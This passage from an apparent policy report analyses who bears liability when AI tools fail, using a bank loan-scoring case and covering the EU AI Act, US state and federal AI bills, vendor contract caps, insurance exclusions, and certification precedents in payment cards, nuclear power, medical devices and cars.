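The drug, device and airline cases are useful mainly for judging a licensing agency. Drug approval hurt small firms most, device approval delayed pioneers, and the Civil Aeronautics Board refused applicants. These outcomes differ too much to support a single prediction about licensing. The effect on entry depends partly on whether officials judge a product's safety or the market's need for another competitor, and on whether they have published their criteria. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act gives officials the Board's power to decide how many companies the market needs.

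Small vendors under the EU's AI Act are much more like app developers and advertising vendors under the GDPR. There are many of them, much of their compliance cost is fixed, and investors cannot tell in advance which will succeed. Their customers may also prefer a large vendor for legal safety. I expect the Act's duties for high-risk systems to reduce entry in fields such as credit scoring, though by less than the headline GDPR figures, because the Act covers fewer products and gives small firms some relief. Established software vendors would benefit most clearly, and the GDPR's record suggests they could do so without having asked for the law.

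The toy law shows a risk in requiring audits of AI models. Large AI developers already have their own testing teams, as Mattel had its own laboratories. A law that let them certify their own models but made smaller companies hire an outside auditor would favor the large developers and weaken checks on the models that most need them.

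## How AI laws, certificates and contracts divide liability

Critics also say that safety rules leave enterprise buyers to pay when AI fails. Whether they do depends on the wording of particular laws and contracts. In the loan case, wrongly rejecting freelancers cost the bank $4 million, and its contract lets it recover at most $300,000 from the vendor. A safety law could make the bank's position worse by protecting the vendor or the developer from lawsuits. It could also give the bank new duties. The bank might owe the state a fine for breaking one, but that would not necessarily make it liable to compensate the freelancers.

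### The bank's duties under the EU's AI Act

If the bank is in Frankfurt, the AI Act treats the vendor as the tool's "provider" and the bank as its "deployer". The vendor has the heavier duties. It must make the tool meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* sets out, and put it through a conformity assessment.

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the bank's duties when using the tool. The bank must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep the tool's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool. If the bank has reason to think that the tool endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the tool and alert the vendor and the authorities. Banks can meet the general duty to monitor the tool by following existing governance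 rules in financial law. For credit scoring, these duties begin on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

A regulator could fine a bank that ignored these duties, but the Act gives the freelancers no right to damages, so they would have to rely on other laws. German law lets people sue over the breach of a statute meant to protect them, even for purely financial loss, but it is unsettled whether the AI Act's duties count.

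Privacy law may be more useful. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the German credit agency SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on its score. The GDPR restricts such decisions and provides for damages, so the freelancers might have a claim against the vendor if it calculated their scores.

### When the buyer becomes the provider

A buyer can also take on the provider's duties, and the European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways. The bank could put its own name on the loan tool, although a contract can leave the duties with the vendor in that case. It could make a "substantial modification" to the tool. Or it could score applicants with a general-purpose chatbot that nobody had classified as high-risk.

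The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. Under amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, it must still give the new provider technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026).

However, a provider owes no such help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A bank that did so anyway would have all of a provider's duties but no right under this rule to the documents it needed to fulfil them. This is the Act's clearest transfer of a burden from a developer to its customer. The exception is reasonable when a developer does not want its model used for lending, but a developer could also add this prohibition to its standard terms and go on selling to banks.

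Asking customers to be careful may not be enough to qualify. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for example, barred customers from automating high-stakes credit decisions without human review. This implies that customers could automate them with review, but the Act can treat a tool as high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

Banks also face some uncertainty about what counts as a substantial modification. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines it as a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Adjusting the tool's rejection threshold within the range the vendor tested should not count, but retraining the tool on the bank's own past loans may. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still writing guidelines on the question,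 according to the think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

If the bank changes nothing, the vendor remains the provider and needs the developer's help to comply. Article 25 requires the vendor and the developer to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the developer will supply. It doesn't require them to agree on who pays for a loss.

### Why a presumption of conformity is not immunity

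A vendor that follows an official EU standard gains a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption "shifts the regulatory burden of proof" to the public authorities, though it can sound like protection from lawsuits. If a German regulator suspected that the loan tool broke the Act's rules on data, the regulator would have to prove it.

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, the presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act's own requirements, so it does not decide the case if a freelancer sues the vendor for negligence. The Act also leaves the EU's other rules on consumer protection and product safety in place. The vendor could still offer its compliance as evidence of reasonable care, and the freelancer could reply that the vendor had ignored months of complaints about irregular income.

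### What the Product Liability Directive covers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

Under the directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that it violated mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Complying with those requirements does not create a presumption that the product was safe.

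If defective AI software set the wrong dose on a hospital pump and injured a patient, the patient could sue both the pump's manufacturer and the software's supplier, and no contract could limit what they owed the patient. A hospital that substantially modified the software outside the manufacturer's control could become liable as a manufacturer.

The directive would provide almost no compensation in the loan case. It lets people claim for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data they do not use professionally, but not for purely financial loss or discrimination alone. The bank cannot claim because it is a company, and for the same reason the hospital could not claim for a ruined pump.

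Businesses therefore have to rely mainly on their contracts to recover their own losses. This gap predates AI safety law, since the 1985 directive also excluded commercial property and purely financial loss. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI, including some for financial loss, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

### American laws and bills

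Several American measures deal with liability more directly, though the ones most generous to developers have not become law.

| Measure | Status | Whom it protects | Effect on the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (federal) | Pending | Developers whose tools licensed professionals use | Probably none |
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Not enacted | Frontier developers, after a catastrophe | None |
| Responsible AI Governance Act (Texas) | In force since January 2026 | Developers and deployers, from state penalties | Little, since private lawsuits continue |
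| Colorado's 2026 law | Applies from January 2027 | Neither side in particular | Divides liability by fault if the rejections were discriminatory |
| SB 813 (California) | Signed in September 2026 | Neither side in particular | Makes some audits relevant evidence |

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), or RISE Act, would make an AI developer immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional" used the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish the product's test results, its limitations and the instructions that shape its behavior, and give professionals clear documentation of known failures. The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the bill in June 2025, and it will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

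That would protect developers from claims of ordinary carelessness, which are much easier to prove than recklessness. The bill defines an error to include false output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm", so a developer could be immune even for a mistake it should have expected. After discovering a new failure, the developer would have 30 days to update its documentation. A person harmed on the tenth day probably could not sue unless the developer had been reckless.

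Suppose a radiologist misses a tumor because an AI tool misread the scan. The patient's loss is $3 million, and a jury would put 60 percent of the fault on the developer, which would owe $1.8 million without the RISE Act. The Act would shift that sum from the developer to someone else. The radiologist might have to pay it in states where one careless party can owe the whole loss, while the patient might never recover it in states where each party owes only its own share.

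The bill would also displace "any claim arising under State law" for such an error, with exceptions such as fraud. This might prevent the radiologist's employer from suing under its contract with the developer. An express indemnity might survive, but the bill doesn't mention one.

The loan tool would probably fall outside the bill. A learned professional must hold a license, owe clients a duty of care and exercise independent judgment. A loan officer works for the bank and generally owes applicants no such duty, and if the tool rejects people automatically, the officer exercises no independent judgment.

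SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI backed, would protect frontier developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer must have published a safety protocol and a transparency report, both of which it would write itself, and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Victims could still sue a company that had used the model carelessly, so an enterprise buyer might face the claim alone. Illinois did not enact this liability protection, though it did enact the annual audits in SB 315.

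The Texas law bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, among other uses. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A firm has a defense if it substantially follows a recognized framework for managing AI risk, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and discovers the violation through its own internal review. This is a safe harbor based on a safety framework, but buyers can use it as well as developers, and it does not stop private lawsuits. A developer also avoids penalties if somebody else puts its system to a prohibited use, which leaves the state to pursue the user. The loan tool misread income by mistake, so the Texas ban would not apply to it.

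Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 that presumed that developers and deployers had used reasonable care if they complied with it, though only in cases brought by the attorney general. In May 2026, before its main duties had taken effect, the legislature replaced it with the law that divides liability by relative fault. Being a freelancer is not a protected characteristic, so the new law would help only if the tool's errors also fell more heavily on a protected group, such as older applicants or one ethnic group.

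### How SB 813 lost its shield

California's SB 813 originally offered protection from lawsuits in exchange for a safety certificate. Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have approved private organizations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defense unless the defendant had acted intentionally.

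This version protected buyers too, so it did not shift losses onto them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software and puts its cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee's staff warned that buyers would have a reason not to examine a certified product, since what they learned could expose them to a claim of intentional harm.

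Developers do not seem to have been behind this offer. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which both represent technology companies, opposed the bill even when it contained near-total immunity. Fathom, an organization that hoped to become a certifier, sponsored the bill. It estimated that only a handful of organizations, including itself, could qualify. Certifiers were therefore the most likely to gain from a barrier to entry.

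After a hearing in April 2025, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The amended bill no longer protected buyers. This version best fits the charge that AI safety rules shift liability onto buyers, although McNerney made the change in response to opponents of immunity, including consumer lawyers.

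The presumption would probably have had a modest effect. A claimant who alleges negligence has to prove carelessness anyway, and this presumption could be rebutted with contrary evidence. It would not have defeated a product liability claim, which does not depend on care. It also covered only personal injury and property damage, so it would not have applied to the freelancers' lost loans.

The presumption was gone by January 2026. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) does not list it among the bill's provisions, and instead describes a state commission that would designate "independent verification organizations" to assess AI. In July the bill still called for the commission to write two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and one for more advanced safety, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)*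 (2026). Amendments on August 24 removed the commission too.

Governor Newsom signed a pared-down version of the bill on September 9. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for the verification organizations. No company has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

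The bank and the vendor can use this clause as well as the developer, and it is not limited to physical harm. It could also hurt a defendant. If an audit had found that the loan tool handled irregular income poorly and the vendor had ignored the finding, the freelancers' lawyers would want the jury to see it. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out when opposing the original bill that courts could already consider such evidence.

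In a letter to McNerney, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that firms would still feel pressure to buy audits defensively. It wanted the law to state that a missing audit could not by itself establish negligence. The final law rules out liability "solely" for failing to meet a standard, so a lawyer could still ask why the bank had bought an unaudited tool. Such questions would favor vendors that can afford audits. The Alliance also complained that the bill never explained who would identify the standards. The clause has no practical effect until someone identifies them.

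OpenAI is a member of the Alliance but supported SB 813, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). It also supported a companion law, AB 1405, which starting in 2029 will bar unregistered auditors from carrying out these audits. SB 813 no longer offered developers a liability shield when OpenAI supported it, so that support is not evidence that OpenAI was seeking one.

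### What courts have done

Courts are already deciding who can be liable without AI-specific laws. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicant Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him by race, age and disability. He sued the vendor, not the employers that rejected him. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated rejecting applicants to its software. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40.

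The case was still being litigated in 2026, and neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. If the theory succeeds, vendors will share liability that might otherwise fall on their customers alone. The theory would be harder to use against the developer of an underlying model. The judge distinguished Workday's alleged role from that of a company whose spreadsheet or email program an employer uses, and a general-purpose model may be closer to the spreadsheet. Mobley's case also concerns employment law, so a court might not extend the theory to lending.

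In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the company that used the AI liable for its error. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip, and in February 2024 the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The decision does not bind other courts, and Moffatt made no claim against whoever had supplied the chatbot.

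California has since barred a similar argument by statute. AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025). The rule applies to both developers and users, who can still dispute causation and how much of the fault belongs to someone else.

### What the contracts say

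TermScout, which analyzes and rates contracts, reported in 2025 that 88 percent of AI vendors capped their liability, compared with 81 percent of software vendors in general. Only 17 percent of AI vendors promised to comply with all applicable laws, compared with 36 percent of software vendors.

The difference in caps is small and may be due to chance. If each group had 100 vendors, chance could easily produce a gap of seven points but would be unlikely to produce one of nineteen. TermScout also did not draw a random sample of the market. A count of vendors gives a startup the same weight as a giant, does not measure the size of the caps, and leaves out the changes that large customers negotiate. The safest conclusion is that most software vendors of every kind cap their liability.

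Safety rules may have contributed to the gap in promises to obey the law. A vendor may hesitate to promise compliance with laws that legislatures keep rewriting, or it may just be a young company with few lawyers. In either case, the vendor must still obey the law, but without the promise, the bank may have no contractual claim if the vendor breaks the law.

Large developers' standard terms follow the usual pattern for software. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms generally limited liability to the fees the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Both companies also promised, with exceptions, to defend customers against claims that their models' output infringed intellectual property, but that promise would not help the bank.

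The effects of the caps accumulate along the supply chain. If the vendor in the loan case pays the developer $200,000 a year, and their contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, the vendor can recover at most $200,000 from the developer, even if the developer's model caused the entire $4 million loss.

| Firm | Recovers from its supplier | Bears in the end | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
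| Bank | $300,000 | $3,700,000 | 92.5% |
| Vendor | $200,000 | $100,000 | 2.5% |
| Developer | – | $200,000 | 5% |

A large bank can often negotiate a higher liability cap, and some national laws restrict such caps. German courts, for example, review standard terms even between businesses and generally will not let a company exclude liability for its own gross negligence. A small lender in the United States that accepts the standard terms online has much less protection.

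### Insurance

The bank's insurer may not pay the remaining $3.7 million, because some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, has offered wording that removes generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover professional errors and the decisions of company directors.

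Berkley's wording matters more here. General liability insurance mainly covers injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation, so it would probably not have paid claims over the rejected loans. A professional liability policy might have paid, but a broad AI exclusion would prevent that. An exclusion in the vendor's policy could also hurt the bank, because an uninsured startup could pay an indemnity only from its own assets.

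These exclusions are optional, and other insurers see a business opportunity. In 2025, Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover for losses from AI that performs worse than expected. Insurers worry that one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once, and they would worry about this even without any safety law.

### Safety rules or ordinary contracting

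The bank bears most of its loss because of the cap in its contract, not because of any safety law. It would still bear $3.7 million if legislators repealed the AI Act, SB 813 and the Texas and Colorado laws. Without the cap, it could try to recover the whole sum from the vendor even with those laws in place.

The laws in force move some work to buyers, most clearly when a European bank becomes the provider of a system whose developer has ruled out high-risk uses. They could also indirectly affect a lawsuit. A vendor could cite the AI Act's duty of human oversight to argue that the bank's staff should have noticed the rejected freelancers. But the Act also requires the vendor to keep records and disclose the tool's limitations, which could help the bank prove the vendor was at fault.

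The argument that AI rules shift liability onto customers is much stronger for the RISE Act, SB 3444 and the May 2025 version of SB 813. Each would have given developers protection from liability in return for safety documents or certificates, without extending that protection to their customers. None of these provisions has become law.

A certificate could shift losses to the buyer even without legislation. If the bank asks for an indemnity, the vendor may offer a certificate instead. A bank that accepts it has some assurance about the vendor's procedures but still has to pay the $3.7 million itself.

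## What certification did to liability in other industries

Other industries have used safety standards and certificates for decades, and their accidents show how much a certificate affects liability. The useful questions for each industry are who wrote the standard, who had to meet it, who paid after a failure, and whether safety improved.

### Payment cards

When a shopper pays by card, the shop's bank sends the request through a network such as Visa to the bank that issued the card. In 2004 the card networks published a common security standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). A council founded by the networks oversees the standard and sent its general manager to testify before Congress in 2014, according to eWeek's *PCI Set to Testify on Security Standards* (2014). Shops must meet the standard, though they usually have no direct contract with the networks.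 Visa's rules make a shop's bank responsible for the shop's security, and the bank's contract with the shop typically makes the shop repay whatever Visa charges the bank.

The security firm Trustwave certified the American retailer Target as compliant on September 20, 2013, Target's chief financial officer wrote in *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy for John J. Mulligan* (Mulligan, 2014). Ten weeks later, intruders began stealing the details of about 40 million cards. Target's *10-Q* (2014), a quarterly report to investors, acknowledged that an investigator working for the card networks had claimed Target was not compliant at the time of the theft.

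Target expected to dispute the networks' claims and then settle them. It agreed to reimburse Visa card issuers up to $67 million, according to Reuters' *Target reaches $67 million agreement with Visa over data breach* (2015). Reuters' *Target to Pay Nearly $40 Million Due to 2013 Data Breach* (2015) reported that Target would pay a further $39.4 million to settle claims by banks. Two banks also sued Trustwave but soon dropped the case.

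Trustwave and the later investigator could both have been right, since a certificate describes a company's security on one day. But the Star Tribune's *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* notes that investigators almost always conclude that a breached company was out of compliance. Poor security does cause breaches, but a broken rule is also easier to find when you already know how the intruder got in.

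The shoe and hat retailer Genesco sued Visa. Intruders had spent a year copying card data from Genesco's network, and Visa charged the retailer's two banks $13.3 million, nearly all of it to reimburse card issuers. The banks collected the money from Genesco under its agreements to indemnify them. *Genesco, Inc. v. Visa U.S.A., Inc.* (2014), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee on what evidence the two sides had to exchange, describes how Visa reached its decision. Trustwave, which Genesco had hired to investigate, found violations of three of the standard's twelve requirements. A Visa employee who reviewed the report disagreed about one of them, the firewall requirement.

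That disagreement did not protect Genesco, because Visa needed to find only one violation that could have exposed card data. Visa's own rules let it decide whether a violation had occurred, calculate the losses and hear any appeal, whereas a court would have judged a negligence claim. Genesco and its banks did not appeal, partly because they thought the process favored Visa. Genesco sued in the banks' place and later reported an $8.9 million gain from settling litigation over the intrusion (Genesco, 2017).

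The wholesaler Jetro had less success. In 2016 a New York court ruled that it could not sue Mastercard over a similar charge, because Mastercard had taken the money from Jetro's bank rather than from Jetro itself. Jetro appealed. Ropes & Gray's *New York Supreme Court Rules That Merchant Lacks Standing to Sue MasterCard* (2016) warned that the ruling, if it stood, would leave merchants "essentially defenseless" against unlawful charges.

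A merchant's contract can also protect it. Spec's, a Texas liquor chain, had not complied with the standard, but its contract with the payment processor First Data excluded liability for indirect losses. Manatt's *Retailer Wins Lawsuit Against Its Merchant Processor* reports that an appeals panel treated the networks' charges as indirect losses, so First Data had to pay them.

It is hard to tell whether PCI DSS made card data safer. Visa and Mastercard keep secret which assessor cleared which merchant, according to the Star Tribune, so outsiders cannot compare breaches at compliant and non-compliant merchants.

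### The chip-card deadline

In 2011 and 2012 the card networks announced a separate rule to encourage Americans to adopt chip cards. From October 1, 2015, a shop without a chip reader would pay for in-person fraud involving a chip card, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. Card issuers had previously paid for most in-person fraud. If the shop had a reader but the issuer had not provided a chip card, the issuer would pay, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The EMV Chip Card Transition* (2016).

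The rule was fairly even-handed, since either side could avoid the extra liability by adopting the technology. It also spread chips quickly. Excluding prepaid cards, the share of in-person card payments that used both a chip card and a chip reader rose from under 5 percent in 2015 to nearly 90 percent in 2022.

The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* gives total debit card fraud and each side's share of it. Multiplying the two gives these losses per $10,000 of spending:

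| Who lost the money | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants | $3.00 | $8.80 |
| Card issuers | $4.70 | $5.00 |
| Cardholders | $0.10 | $3.80 |
| Total | $7.80 | $17.60 |

Merchants' losses nearly tripled, while issuers' barely changed. The chip rule explains only part of this difference. The Federal Reserve attributes much of the increase in the merchants' share to the growth of online shopping, where merchants already bore most of the losses from fraud. In some countries, online fraud jumped as soon as chips made in-person fraud harder, but *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) found a gradual rise there.

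In-person purchases are a better test of the rule. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, merchants lost $7.90 per $10,000 of in-person debit spending in 2021, while issuers lost $4.30. Issuers had previously borne most of these losses.

Safety improved much less than chip use grew. On the Visa-type networks, counterfeit cards cost $9.00 per $10,000 of in-person debit spending in 2015 and $8.00 in 2023, according to a 2026 update from the Kansas City Fed. On the debit networks that traditionally ask for a PIN, the cost fell from $3.20 to $2.20. Counterfeiting might have become much worse without chips, but total in-person fraud in 2023 was still $14.20 per $10,000 on the Visa-type networks and $5.10 on the PIN networks, compared with $1.00 in Australia and $0.70 in the European Economic Area.

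One likely reason is that a chip stops a thief from copying a card but not from using a stolen one. Many countries also required a PIN. The Visa-type networks in the United States accepted a signature instead, and in 2018 they stopped requiring even that. Losses from lost and stolen cards on these networks tripled, from $1.60 per $10,000 in 2015 to $4.80 in 2023. Mulligan told the Senate that Target had supported PINs and was spending $100 million on chip technology. Merchants paid for new equipment but could not make the networks require PINs, the stronger form of the standard.

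### Nuclear power

Governments write the safety rules for nuclear plants, and the operator, usually an electric utility, needs a license to run one. The operator is the reactor maker's customer, and the law deliberately makes it pay for accidents.

Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, victims of a nuclear accident can claim only from the plant's operator, an arrangement lawyers call "channeling". Victims do not have to prove carelessness, and the operator must carry insurance. The operator can recover what it pays from the reactor maker only if their contract expressly allows this, and from an individual only if that person meant to cause the damage.

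The Price-Anderson Act, which the US Congress passed in 1957, reaches much the same result through insurance. Victims may sue the reactor maker, but the operator's policy covers anyone liable for the accident. If that policy's $500 million runs out, all the country's reactor operators contribute, for a total of about $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay more.

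Suppliers wanted this protection. In the 1950s General Electric and Westinghouse told Congress that they could not risk their whole companies on reactor sales. A firm might sell a part for $1 million and face claims for $1 billion. Channeling also helped the public. Insurers could offer only limited cover, and separate policies for every supplier of a plant would have used it up faster. Victims could claim from one insured company without finding out which supplier was at fault.

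After the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The plant's owner sued the reactor maker, Babcock & Wilcox, for $4 billion over its own losses, but settled for about $37 million in discounts on future services. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the Tokyo Electric Power Company paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, with help from the Japanese government. About 3,800 people sued the reactor makers and lost, because Japanese law put all the liability on the operator.

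American reactors became much more reliable after Three Mile Island, with unplanned automatic shutdowns falling from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by 2000. Price-Anderson may have helped. It requires operators to contribute to damages from one another's accidents, which gives them a reason to watch one another, and in 1979 they set up their own inspection body. But regulation also became stricter, and the two effects are hard to separate. Channeling liability to operators gives reactor makers less reason to look for flaws in their designs.

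### India's attempt to hold suppliers liable

India departed from this model in 2010. Many Indian politicians did not want to shield foreign suppliers after a 1984 gas leak at an American-controlled pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people. The 2010 law made the operator compensate victims but let it recover the money from a supplier whose defective equipment or substandard services had caused the accident. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), then in opposition, joined left-wing parties in resisting American pressure to weaken the clause, according to The South First's *Modi's SHANTI Bill promises peace for nuclear suppliers*.

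No American company built a reactor in India under that law. ThePrint (2025) calls the right of recourse a big stumbling block for private companies, but there were others. India prohibited private control of nuclear plants (World Nuclear News, *India's Lok Sabha passes SHANTI atomic energy bill*), and Westinghouse, a leading candidate to supply reactors, filed for bankruptcy in 2017. A Russian state company kept building reactors at Kudankulam, though. Supplier liability probably discouraged sellers, but India's experience cannot show by how much. It also cannot show whether the clause made reactors safer, because India had no major nuclear accident in those years.

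In December 2025 India's Parliament, now led by the BJP, replaced the 2010 law with the SHANTI Act, as King Stubb & Kasiva's *Recasting India's Nuclear Law* (2026) reports. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* considers the removal of the clause on defective equipment perhaps the new law's most significant change. An operator can still negotiate a right of recourse in its contract. CSIS's *Back in Play* concludes that American companies can now compete for Indian reactor sales.

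According to the Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025), the country's new law doubles the operator's maximum liability for the largest nuclear plants to 30 billion rupees. The government covers the rest, up to 300 million special drawing rights, an international unit of account. That is roughly $400 million, less than 1 percent of the compensation paid after Fukushima. Victims of a similar disaster in India would depend on further help from the government and an international fund.

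Critics objected to both the protection and its timing. The Wire's *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers* points out that the law also keeps accident claims out of the civil courts. The South First notes that the Trump administration was demanding more business for American companies in trade talks. This is consistent with regulatory capture by foreign suppliers, but India also had a public reason for the change. It wanted far more nuclear power, and most other countries already channeled liability to operators.

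### Medical devices and drugs

In 1976 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over medical devices and barred states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court has given device makers very different levels of protection from lawsuits, depending on how closely the agency examined the device.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr sued after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the device as substantially equivalent to one already on the market, through a type of review that took about 20 hours on average. The Court let her claims proceed because the agency had compared the pacemaker with an older device and had never decided that its design was safe.

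*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery. The FDA had approved the catheter after its full premarket review, which took about 1,200 hours on average. The Supreme Court voted eight to one to block claims that the catheter's design or label should have differed from what the agency approved. A patient can still sue if the maker broke the agency's requirements.

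Justice Scalia reasoned in *Riegel* that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it saved, while the FDA considers both. Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that Congress passed the 1976 law to protect patients and gave no sign that it meant to take away their right to sue. Both arguments depend on the quality of the review. If the agency misses a defect, the patient may have no claim against the maker. The loss then stays with the patient or the patient's health insurer, unless a doctor or hospital was careless. Riegel's doctor had inflated the catheter beyond the pressure on its label, so the maker was not obviously at fault in that case.

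The learned intermediary rule also protects makers. In most American states, the maker of a prescription drug or device can meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctor, who knows the patient's history and decides whether the treatment is worth the risk. If the doctor ignores the warning, the patient may have a claim against the doctor but not against the maker for failing to warn. The maker can still be liable for a warning that misled the doctor or for a manufacturing defect.

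There is little evidence on how either rule affected safety. Device makers improved their products for many reasons after 2008, and patients' injuries depend on doctors as well as devices, so simply comparing injuries before and after *Riegel* would not show the ruling's effect. The learned intermediary rule is even harder to test, because courts adopted it gradually and most states now have it.

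### Breast implants and the certifier

In Europe, a medical device maker may need a private company's certification before it can sell its product. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system that was supposed to ensure that breast implants from the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) met EU safety requirements. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling its implants with cheap industrial silicone. More than 300,000 women worldwide had received them. PIP collapsed, and its founder went to prison for fraud.

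PIP could not pay, so many women sued TÜV, the certifier PIP had chosen and paid. TÜV had told PIP when it would visit, and PIP had hidden the industrial silicone beforehand. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test implants or examine business records, but had to act if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The Court left it to each country's law to decide whether a certifier that failed to act owed patients damages.

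Courts reached different results. Germany's highest civil court rejected one woman's claim in 2017, but accepted in a later case that a certifier could in principle be liable. In 2021 a Paris appeal court held TÜV liable to some of the women. By then they had waited more than ten years, and women and national health systems had paid for many of the operations to remove the implants.

The certificate did not keep dangerous implants off the market, but the scandal led to stricter rules. EU law now requires certifiers to visit device makers unannounced at least once every five years. A certifier that could be liable also has more reason to check more than the paperwork, but it will probably charge more, and small manufacturers would find that hardest to afford.

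### Cars

American car law shows that a safety standard does not have to protect the manufacturer from lawsuits. Since 1966 a federal agency has written minimum standards for equipment such as brakes and seat belts, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. The same law provides that meeting a standard does not exempt anyone from liability under common law, which judges develop through their decisions.

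Suppose a courier company buys a van whose brakes meet the federal standard but fail on long descents. If the van hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can still sue the manufacturer, arguing that the brakes were defective. The jury can treat compliance as evidence that the design was sound, but it doesn't have to treat it as conclusive. The courier company would be liable if its driver was careless or it had neglected maintenance, but it would not take on the manufacturer's liability merely because the van met the standard.

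In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court limited lawsuits against manufacturers that had complied with a federal safety standard. Alexis Geier was badly injured in a 1987 Honda Accord without a driver's airbag, and argued that Honda should have installed one. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among airbags, automatic seat belts and other devices while the country learned which worked best. The Court blocked her claim, five to four, because a duty to install airbags would have defeated that plan. The Court read this limit narrowly in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). A federal standard let Mazda fit a lap belt instead of a lap-and-shoulder belt in one rear seat, but the family of a woman who died wearing the lap belt could still sue, because giving manufacturers that choice was not an important aim of the standard.

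US traffic deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023. The federal car safety agency estimated that vehicle safety technology saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. Better roads and less drunk driving also helped. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers responded to safer cars by taking more risks, though later studies mostly found that this canceled only part of the benefit. The record is strong evidence that manufacturers can improve safety and stay in business without immunity, though it does not prove that lawsuits made cars safer.

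### Which of these features AI law has

Customers most clearly bore liability where they also had to meet the standard, as with shops that had to secure card data and utilities that needed a license to run a reactor. When the standard applied to the manufacturer, as with cars, customers did not automatically take over the manufacturer's liability. American frontier laws such as SB 53 put their duties on developers, and the EU's AI Act puts the heavier duties for a high-risk product on the vendor, so both are closer to car law. The main exception is a buyer that becomes the provider by adapting a general-purpose model for high-risk work.

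Several specific legal features did the shifting, and AI law has only some of them:

| Feature | Where it shifted losses | Position in AI |
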